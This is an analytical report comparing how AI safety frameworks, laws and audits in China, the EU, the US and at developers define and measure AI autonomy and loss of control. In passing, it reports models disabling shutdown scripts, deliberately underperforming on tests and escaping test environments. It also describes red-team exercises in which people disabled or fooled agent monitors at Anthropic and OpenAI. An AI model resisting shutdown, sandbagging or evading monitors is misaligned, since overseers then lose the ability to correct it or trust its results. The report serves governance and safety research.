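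*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the broadest of the Chinese documents. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, released it on September 14 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The committee introduced principles for grading risk in the 2025 edition, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, and version 3.0 keeps an annex for them. A risk's grade depends on the scenario in which the AI is used, its "level of intelligence" and the scale of its use. Countermeasures should match the grade.

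None of the three is called autonomy. The level of intelligence is closest to capability, while scenario and scale describe deployment. When the programmer turned off approvals and went home, she did not change her agent's intelligence or the number of people using it, and arguably did not change the scenario. A reviewer who applied only these three headings could give the agent the same grade before and after, even though the programmer had much less control over it afterwards.

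TC260 covers autonomy more directly in three parts of its risk classification. A box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour", under risks inherent in models, describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. TC260 warns that such behaviour could become a bigger problem as models grow more autonomous, because people might be unable to interrupt them or trust their test results. Under risks from applications, it lists agents that have too many permissions, misunderstand their instructions, call compromised tools or rely on corrupted memories. It places escape from human control under wider risks to society.

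This arrangement usefully separates what a model might do from what its owner has allowed, but it splits evidence about a single incident across several headings. If an agent with excessive permissions resisted shutdown, the permissions would count as an application risk and the resistance as a model risk.

The framework's longest annex, nine pages in the Chinese text, is a risk management framework for agents. In an interview in Li's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes the attention to agents as a structural shift in governance. Wen says the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. It could therefore influence companies more than its formal status suggests. A researcher at a state institute that helped write the framework described risk assessment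 as a combination of self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. He spoke in a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, which China National Radio's website republished as *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

In May 2026, China's internet regulator and two other government bodies issued a separate policy on agents, the *Implementation Opinions*, which comes closer to a scale of granted autonomy. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first sign that China is treating agents as a distinct subject of regulation. According to AlgeriaTech's summary, the policy divides decisions into three classes: those that only the user may make, those that an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those that an agent may make autonomously. For agents in healthcare, finance, transport and public safety, it also requires filing, testing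 before deployment and the ability to recall them.

The classes apply to decisions, so one agent's decisions can fall into all three. A shopping agent might compare prices by itself, need authorisation to place an order and never be allowed to take out a loan. This avoids assigning a single level to the whole agent, a practice that caused much of the trouble with the research taxonomies. It also makes the classification harder to summarise, because "autonomous" describes only some of the agent's decisions.

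A Chinese guide from June 2026 uses the word in another way. The news site Xinhuanet and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote it for assistant agents. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (Cao and Xiang, 2026) lists its five levels as basic, advanced, autonomous, collaborative and self-governing. The levels grade protection against attack, although their names resemble a scale of independence. A "self-governing" agent at level 5 can withstand the most persistent attackers and leaves a traceable record. The top level is therefore a recommendation, whereas on most other scales it is a reason for concern. The guide is not law, but Xinhuanet and the academy intend companies and government bodies to choose products by these levels.

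### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Term used | Are levels of autonomy defined? | Who sets the levels or thresholds? | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Varying levels of autonomy"; "level of autonomy" | No | Nobody; the provider and deployer match oversight to the system | Binding; high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control; systemic risk tiers | No; signatories must define measurable risk tiers | Each developer | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties |
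| California SB 53 | Conduct with "no meaningful human oversight"; evading control | No; the law fixes the size of the harm | Each large developer, for capability thresholds | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same as California | No | Each large developer | Binding from January 2027 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Level of autonomy; human involvement | Degrees of human involvement, without set duties for each | Each organisation that deploys an agent | Voluntary |
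| China's Framework 3.0 | Level of intelligence; loss of control | No; it grades risk by scenario, intelligence and scale | TC260 sets the principles; companies assess themselves, with outside checks | Not mandatory, but a benchmark for regulators |
| China's *Implementation Opinions* | User-only, user-authorised and autonomous decisions | Three classes of decision | Three government bodies | Government policy, with filing and testing duties in sensitive sectors |

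## Does the mismatch hamper comparison, auditing and regulation?

The law mostly lets developers write their own thresholds, so anyone who wants to know which company is more careful must first translate between their vocabularies. The mismatch could make frameworks harder to compare, make outside audits less useful, and leave governments unsure what they are buying or regulating. The evidence is strongest for comparison, where published tables contain visible translation errors. In auditing, secrecy and imprecise measurement have caused more trouble than terminology. The argument about procurement and regulation relies mainly on hypothetical examples.

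### Comparing frameworks

For its index grading AI companies on safety, the Future of Life Institute translated the frameworks in force in late 2025 into two terms from risk management. A *key risk indicator* is a sign that a danger has reached a certain level, and a *key control indicator* is a standard that the matching safeguards must meet. The last column of the table shows what the translation left out or could not supply.

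| Framework | Risk indicators | Control indicators | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 | Two thresholds for weapons and two for AI research | ASL-3 safeguards, and ASL-4 safeguards that Anthropic had not defined | The autonomy checkpoint |
| OpenAI 2 | High and Critical | Security and safeguards against misuse and misalignment at High; a halt to development at Critical | The Research Categories |
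| Google DeepMind 3.0 | Critical Capability Levels | Security levels for misuse; monitoring for misalignment | The optional status of that monitoring |
| Meta 1.1 | Threat scenarios | None | Details of the scenarios, which Meta withholds |
| xAI, August 2025 | Limits on benchmark results | None tied to the limits | Any link between a limit and a particular harm |

Anthropic's checkpoint fits neither column well, because it did not trigger a fixed set of safeguards. The institute counts it as a threshold when describing Anthropic's risk tolerance but leaves it out of the list of indicators.

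The entry for Google DeepMind contains a plainer mistake. It lists automated monitoring as required at the first misalignment level. Version 2.0 required it, but version 3.0, the one named in the column heading, made it optional. The level's definition was the same in both versions, which may explain the mistake.

The institute also treats Anthropic's capability thresholds as the upper limit of the risk the company accepts, which is a larger change of meaning. Anthropic used those thresholds to decide when its protections needed upgrading. A model that crosses a threshold can still pose little risk if its safeguards are good, and faulty tests can place a model that poses considerable risk below the threshold.

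METR and the institute compared the same editions and list the same dangers for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For Anthropic, METR adds cyber operations, which the company's policy discussed at the time without setting a threshold. The two apparently differed over whether a company "covers" a danger before it sets a threshold for it.

METR's table of the dangers each framework covers is inconsistent about what counts as covered. It lists misalignment for Google DeepMind, whose section on the subject was only illustrative. For OpenAI, it lists only the three Tracked Categories and omits the Research Categories, where OpenAI had put most autonomy risks. Someone who read only the table would conclude that Google DeepMind had addressed misalignment and OpenAI had not, although both had written about it and made few binding commitments.

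Counting which policies contain an element hides other differences. METR finds accountability provisions in all twelve policies, so the count does not separate a company with a board committee from one with a vaguer promise. METR does not include NVIDIA among the nine developers with capability thresholds, even though NVIDIA scores its models from 1 to 5 and reviews those with high scores more closely. METR partly offsets this problem by printing long extracts under each heading, so readers can check its classification against the original wording.

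These errors are few, and anyone can find them by checking the documents, but most concern autonomy. The developers' entries for biological and chemical weapons are much easier to compare, because all of them are defined roughly by how much a model would help a person with a given level of training.

### METR's audit of Anthropic's research threshold

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is the fullest public example of an outsider checking an autonomy threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report, as it notes in the introduction (*Risk Report*, 2026). METR examined the section on that threshold as part of a wider study of how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

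METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. For eleven weeks ending on October 29, it kept the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and read the private version of the Risk Report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

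METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". These findings are compatible, because an early warning should come before serious danger. They would look contradictory to anyone who reads a threshold as a limit on acceptable risk, as in the Future of Life Institute's translation.

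Part of the disagreement between METR and Anthropic came from wording. In its public report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right. But the misleading phrase was ordinary English, and an agreed definition of acceleration would not have stopped Anthropic from using it.

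Measurement was a bigger source of doubt. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth. The threshold requires a factor of 2, among other conditions.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
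| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include, which also affects the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal releases raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

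All these figures are for October, while the dispute over the Risk Report concerns July. They still show how hard it would be to tell a company just below the threshold from one just above it. The confidence interval in the October analysis is more than forty times as wide as the gap between 2 and the 1.97 that METR derived from Anthropic's private figures.

To meet the threshold, a speed-up must also come substantially from AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to METR, much of the remaining evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the researchers at both organisations who could see it were unsure how to combine it to settle the matter.

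For everyone else, missing evidence is the main obstacle. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories move faster. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed this, and also that it risked losing future access if it criticised redactions.

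In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read Anthropic's policy alongside METR's assessment and concluded that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study, and she relied on public evidence without seeing the redacted material. Her conclusion concerns the autumn, so it does not directly contradict METR's more cautious one about July. It also depends on the baseline. She compares the past year with the one before it, but the policy requires double the best sustained pace from before AI gave significant help. If the months before October 2025 were unusually slow, which METR considers possible, the same data could meet her test but not Anthropic's.

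Most of the disagreement between METR and Anthropic comes from measurement, and a smaller part comes from wording. Differences between developers' vocabularies played no part, because the disagreement involved only one company's definition.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the previous Risk Report, supports the same point. According to METR, Anthropic's autonomy tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative, so the company's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in such a small sample. METR found the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate, and agreed that the risk was very low only because of later evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

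One of METR's objections was that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of substantial acceleration before full automation. This objection was conceptual, so a larger survey about whether Claude could replace researchers would not have resolved it.

Anthropic's risk rating for automated research is hard to follow over time. METR reports the February rating as "very low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, says the August rating stayed at "low", with less conviction than before. METR expected Anthropic to revise the February text after its review, which may explain the difference. A reader comparing only the labels could not tell whether Anthropic thought the risk had risen.

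### Outside evaluation of other autonomy risks

METR has also examined autonomy risks at other developers, often under names that the developers' frameworks did not use.

| Developer and period | Subject of the evaluation | Nearest term in the developer's framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Risk of catastrophic loss of control from GPT-5 | Several Research Categories |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The company's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage | No separate sabotage threshold until 2026 |
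| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Misalignment risk from agents used inside the companies | A sabotage threshold, a stealth level, nothing at Meta, and Research Categories |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | The misalignment section of the August Risk Report | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings |

METR evaluated GPT-5 even though OpenAI's framework had no binding level for the danger that METR was assessing. It used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about whether the results could be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the evaluation increased METR's confidence in its measurements. METR also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

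METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, is the most useful study for judging whether mismatched terms obstruct an audit. METR assessed agents at all four for the risk of a "rogue deployment". It used its own term, so the companies did not need to agree on one. The differences would matter more after the audit. If METR had found a serious problem at Meta, no autonomy threshold in Meta's 2025 framework would have specified a response.

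Other exercises tested oversight directly, without using thresholds. In one, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents (METR, 2026). METR judged that this would be very hard for current models, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

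Terminology can still mislead readers of an audit. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) refers to an "ASL-4 Autonomy threshold", but Anthropic's policy at the time had no threshold by that name. A reader might take it to mean AI R&D-4, which did not require ASL-4 security, or AI R&D-5, which did.

"External review" is another loose term. METR published two reviews of the August Risk Report about two weeks apart. One drew on the eleven weeks of access described above. The other, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Both count as external reviews, but the first is much stronger evidence.

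### Buying and regulating agents

*Lost in Definition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest argument that loose definitions harm governments. It concentrates on the word "agentic" and on national security. If vendors can call anything from a short script to an independent decision system an agent, testers have no standard set of tests to apply. A buyer who asks for "agentic capabilities" may receive a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than the buyer realised. Reviewers may then not know which legal and safety checks the system needs.

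CSIS compared leading firms' definitions of agents and found that they differ over features such as memory, planning and learning. All the definitions require some autonomy, but the firms disagree about what counts as autonomy. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey describes a customer service chatbot as a rudimentary agent. Two vendors could therefore offer very different products in response to the same tender for an agent, and both could honestly claim to meet it.

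This comparison shows that the definitions differ, but not that the difference has spoiled a purchase, a test or an investigation, and CSIS names no case in which it did. Its examples are hypothetical, such as an army that might deploy a "simple planning assistant" and discover that it had reduced debate among the staff. They are plausible, and failed defence purchases do not always become public, but they are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs or how much harm it does.

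Even without agreed terms, a buyer can also avoid much of the danger by specifying in the contract which databases a system may change, which actions need approval and who must be able to stop the system. CSIS similarly proposes that vendors fill in a sheet for each product, classifying it by its place in a workflow, its authority, how it works with people, who is responsible for it, how earlier design choices shape its output, and which human routines it disrupts.

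These questions are about granted autonomy, oversight and the surrounding organisation, yet CSIS calls the classification "capability-based" and the form a "capability sheet". An AI developer asked for a capability sheet might reasonably send benchmark results, which would answer none of these questions. This mislabelling is better evidence for CSIS's general point than its hypothetical cases are.

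The mismatch is less of a problem for regulators than for buyers as long as regulators hold each company to its own framework, as California does. An official can check whether Anthropic followed its framework without knowing what OpenAI means by "tracked", but would need to compare the companies' terms to decide whether one company's thresholds were too lax or to write a threshold for everyone.

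The nearest real example is Anthropic's stock market filing. In the November 2 version, Cotra notes, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" its research threshold. In the amended November 10 version, it wrote that it had met the threshold, a day after stating in a system card that its newest model probably had not. Investors had good reason to be puzzled, but the statement in the filing was about the company and the one in the system card was about a single model. Because both were made under the same policy, a vocabulary shared with other developers would not have removed the confusion, although a clearer statement of what the threshold applies to might have.

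### The case against a common vocabulary

Some people would object that the words differ because the policies do. OpenAI's fivefold test and Anthropic's twofold test reflect different judgements about when to act, and calling both "dramatic acceleration" would hide that difference. The Future of Life Institute's translation shows the danger, because it made a trigger for better safeguards look like a limit on risk. The EU code of practice partly standardises the format, but two companies can still use "tier 1" for different dangers.

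This is a good argument against a shared scale of levels, but a weaker one against shared names for what is being graded. If every developer stated whether a threshold measured capability, permission or actual use, each could still set its own thresholds, and the remaining disagreements would be easier to see.

Variety can also help developers learn. If a standards committee had fixed the terms in 2023, it would probably have made autonomous replication the central danger, which the leading companies have since demoted. Variety has also let developers try two kinds of threshold, where a single early standard would have allowed only one. xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores, while most others used descriptions. xAI's limits turned out to be easy to check but poorly connected to any harm, and the descriptions, which are connected to harms, are hard to test.

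The measurements are also still changing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. A standard built around today's tests might be out of date before anyone adopts it.

But learning from variety requires someone to compare the results, and the mismatch makes that harder. Much of the variation also doesn't test anything. For example, OpenAI and Google use "tracked" in opposite ways, and nobody will learn about AI risk from that difference. Developers could agree on terms like this and still test different thresholds.

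A further objection is that common terms encourage people to compare numbers that should not be compared. For example, two figures describe AI "accelerating research" at Anthropic. In informal polls in October, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that AI roughly doubled the company's rate of progress that month.

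Cotra explains how both could be roughly true. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, she estimates, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives them equal weight:

algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

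If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, research labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to around ten, because researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. The model is crude and she stresses the uncertainty, but it shows that someone asked how much AI speeds up research could honestly answer 2, 3 or 10.

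Task length, another popular measure, has a similar weakness. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's estimates of the length of task that models can complete half the time. The rate at which this length doubles changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the figures for how long people take could shift individual models' estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with an estimated horizon of 10 hours might really have one of 4 hours or 23. A rule that applied from exactly 10 hours would therefore seem more precise than it is, even if everybody defined the measure identically.

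A single number can mislead, but more exact language would fix this. The false equivalence in the polls arises because people use one phrase for both "faster staff" and "faster progress in capabilities". The two need separate names, and each figure needs its range.

### Terminology and other causes

No published study seems to isolate the effect of terminology from that of vague thresholds, missing data or weak enforcement, and the cases above allow only a rough separation. In METR's review of the research threshold, both sides worked from one company's wording and saw much of the same private data, but they still could not say with confidence whether the July models had crossed the threshold. At least in that case, standardising terms across the industry would not have removed the main difficulty. By contrast, missing data cannot explain the Future of Life Institute's mistake about Google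 DeepMind, because both editions were public. The likeliest cause is that the Institute overlooked a change in the duty because the definition had stayed the same.

Better definitions would not solve problems of enforcement either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August Risk Report and had not used it. Whether to request a review was a separate decision from how to define the report's terms.

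A small experiment could separate the causes. Researchers would write files on several fictional models, with test results, permissions and records of use, and ask assessors to apply two developers' frameworks to each. One group would use the frameworks as published. A second would use versions with common terms but the same thresholds. A third would use versions that keep the original terms but replace words such as "moderate" and "substantially" with numbers. A fourth would use the original frameworks with fuller test results. The researchers would compare how often assessors in each group agreed, and how often they correctly explained why the two frameworks led to different verdicts.

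Common terms would probably help most in explaining why two developers reached different verdicts, because that requires knowing whether they measured the same thing. An assessor applying a single framework needs to understand only that framework's terms.

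## What has been done to harmonise the terms?

Efforts to harmonise AI safety terms differ mainly in how much they would standardise. The narrowest would standardise only words or the outline of a document. Others would standardise a measurement, a threshold on that measurement, or the duty that follows when a system passes the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI could agree on what "automated AI research" means and still measure it differently. They could agree on a measurement but set different thresholds, such as twofold and fivefold. Even if they set the same threshold, one might halt development when a system passed it while the other wrote a report.

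Developers have begun to accept some of the same duties, such as letting outside assessors work on their premises, but they still have no common threshold for any autonomy risk.

### A shared outline for safety frameworks

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them. All twelve developers in METR's comparison were signatories, so the commitments probably did a lot to spread the format.

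They also allowed the mismatch, because a company could define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the deployment setting. Google's capability levels, xAI's lying rate and NVIDIA's risk score all qualify, although nobody could rank a model on all three.

Ministers at the same summit issued a separate statement that named autonomous replication and evasion of human oversight as possible sources of severe risk. Their governments planned to work on shared thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit produced none. By April 2025, the three leading developers had dropped or demoted their own thresholds for replication.

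The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has worked on the same outline from the companies' side. Its 2025 technical reports describe how members classify risks, set thresholds, test capabilities and choose safeguards. The risks covered include autonomy. The reports record common practice, and each member can still write its own definitions, as Anthropic and Google did several times in 2026.

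The Forum has since proposed a way to rate jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. This proposal is more ambitious but covers a narrower subject. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the rating covers how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easily someone can use it. Ferreira likens it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to score software flaws from 0 to 10.

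The older system has a feature worth copying in autonomy ratings, although jailbreak ratings themselves do not grade autonomy. Each score comes with a short code that records the answers behind it, so a reader can see whether a flaw scored highly because it is easy to exploit or because it does great damage. An autonomy rating could likewise list capability, permission, observed independence and oversight separately. The programmer's coding agent would then have the same capability entry in the afternoon and overnight, but the other entries would change.

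### Crosswalks between schemes

The US standards institute, NIST, has published several crosswalks between its AI Risk Management Framework and other documents, including an ISO/IEC standard and Singapore's AI Verify testing framework. These match processes, such as documenting a risk or assigning someone to manage it, but do not convert one scale of autonomy into another. For developers' frameworks, the nearest equivalents are comparison tables from METR and the Future of Life Institute, but autonomy is hard to compare in both.

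Part of the trouble is that a two-column table offers only one relation between terms, which is that they match. Librarians who link subject catalogues have a better method. The web standard they use, SKOS, distinguishes exact matches from close, broader, narrower and merely related ones. A crosswalk of autonomy terms could do the same:

| Term | Nearest counterpart | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI, High in the same area | Close match |
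| Google, full automation of AI research | Anthropic, full substitution for its research staff | Overlapping: different teams and cost limits |
| Google, Stealth and Situational Awareness | Anthropic, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Related: ability alone, against ability with access and reliance |
| OpenAI, autonomous replication and adaptation | Google, no level since February 2025 | No match |

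Such a table needs a date on every entry. The changelog of Anthropic's policy lists five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, so anyone who published a table in February would have had to check it four more times by July 8. Developers are best placed to keep the table current because they know when a definition has changed. OpenAI could start with its own two frameworks.

The phrase "loss of control" is becoming common even without a crosswalk. The EU's code of practice, OpenAI's newer framework and several American proposals all use it, as does TC260's Chinese framework, which has a full official English translation. The EU's and OpenAI's definitions nearly match, but the phrase may mean different things in the other documents.

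### The time horizon as a common unit

A common unit would let companies that use different terms report comparable results. The leading candidate for autonomy is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

To calculate it, METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

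chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *k* describes how steeply the model's success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

People outside the field can understand hours of human work, and the scale has no top level, though models can still complete every task in the set. Anthropic's former autonomy checkpoint used a similar measure, but none of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google states a current autonomy threshold as a time horizon.

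One reason for caution is that a model's 50% horizon doesn't show how reliable the model is on shorter tasks. Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of 16 hours, but *k* is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, while the second reaches 80% only on one-hour tasks. If a company wanted 99% reliability before it let the first model work alone, the model would be limited by the formula to tasks of less than ten minutes, although nobody should trust a fitted curve that far from its middle. METR also reports horizons at 80% success, and a shared standard should require at least the 50% and 80% horizons.

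The choice of tasks matters even more. In a 2025 analysis, METR found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Models have improved greatly since, but a horizon is still meaningless without a named set of tasks. If two companies each reported a "20-hour horizon" on private tasks, their results would be barely comparable.

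Finally, the time horizon measures only autonomous capability. It does not capture stealth or whether a user has turned off approvals. It is therefore a reasonable common unit for long-range autonomy and part of the evidence on automated research, but a poor unit for sabotage or loss of control. Even where it is suitable, its estimates may be systematically wrong, so it would work better as a trigger for closer examination than as an exact legal limit.

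### OpenAI's proposals for shared measurements

OpenAI made two proposals for common standards in the autumn of 2026. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 21, calls for a mechanism to link national and international standards, and for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. It begins with recursive self-improvement and argues that the United States should lead. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* that the plan followed talks between the United States and China.

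OpenAI published the second proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on November 30 under the names of Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Its two principles are that there should be limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people, which should evolve over time, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

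According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary from ai-today.org, OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model. The company suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold, and it has published the history of its own perplexity scores to encourage a common measure.

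Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. For example, if a model gives every correct next token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely options.

This measure takes little compute, is precise and is hard to saturate, but companies need careful rules before they can compare their scores. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one in sixteen. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 16. The other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in four, so its perplexity is 4. The first score is four times the second, even though the models predict the word equally well. A shared standard would have to calculate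 scores per character instead of per token, use the same text for every model, and keep that text out of the training data.

Even a perfect perplexity score would measure only very general capability. It would not show whether a model can work for days, hide its actions or evade a monitor, and it would not change with the permissions a deployer granted. OpenAI's choice of monitoring for the first check partly makes up for this by pairing a measure of capability with one of oversight.

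The proposal does not specify the threshold or what a developer must do to pass the check. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI presents the document as a starting point and a lab that holds back alone does risk losing ground to its rivals. But until someone supplies the numbers, no developer could break the rule, and OpenAI's own framework already has thresholds with safeguards attached.

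An earlier critique by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) also applies here. In June, the institute annotated a plan called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It objected that there were no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement and loss of control, and that the plan left the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to develop them later with the companies being tested. The institute expected this to take years, and warned that if Congress overrode state laws first, there could be a period with no working state or federal rules.

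In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, OpenAI again asks for harmonised frameworks for transparency and accountability. The paper's detailed proposals concern cybersecurity, and proposals on the pace of development are to follow.

### A government hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would take the choice of thresholds away from companies. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

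The proposal argues that everything else depends on a "common measuring stick". Without one, regulators have nothing to require, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts struggle to decide who is liable. This is largely right about thresholds, but some duties, such as reporting incidents, can work without a scale.

It names two models for the scale, the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The department sorts nuclear facilities mainly by how much radioactive material they hold, which inspectors can measure. A biosafety level, by contrast, is a set of precautions that a laboratory chooses by considering both the organism and the work done with it. For the virus that causes COVID-19, American guidance put routine diagnostic tests at level 2 but growing the virus at level 3.

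Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels, and at first used the same names for the hazard and the precautions. A government scale would need separate names for the two from the start.

Loss of control also has no equivalent of an inventory of radioactive material. Six months is probably enough to agree on levels for biological weapons, because developers' definitions are already similar. For loss of control, the agencies could publish the wording and duties for each level in that time, but given the institute's objection, they would probably still lack reliable tests for assigning a model to a level. The scale might then rest on adjectives such as "moderate", as the developers' policies do, but the agencies would all use the same adjectives, and a company could not soften them by itself.

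In Britain, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the country's regulation of AI and puts defining the harms and acceptable risks first.

### Common duties and standards of proof

In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic tries to harmonise how strong an argument for safety must be and leaves vocabulary mostly alone. It concedes that this creates a problem, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. Until governments arrange this, standards organisations or auditors could do it voluntarily. Where it becomes national law, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their "standards of evidence" to prevent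 a race to the bottom.

Nobody has adopted the recommendations as a common rule, but the other two leading developers are also moving towards safety cases. Google requires them at its critical levels. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI treats that as a distant aim.

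OpenAI's version of the duty applies to every frontier training run, whatever level the model has reached. Companies could therefore adopt the same duty without first agreeing on what "High" or "moderate" means. They would still need to agree on which runs count as frontier, but that is easier than deciding whether a model could undermine human control.

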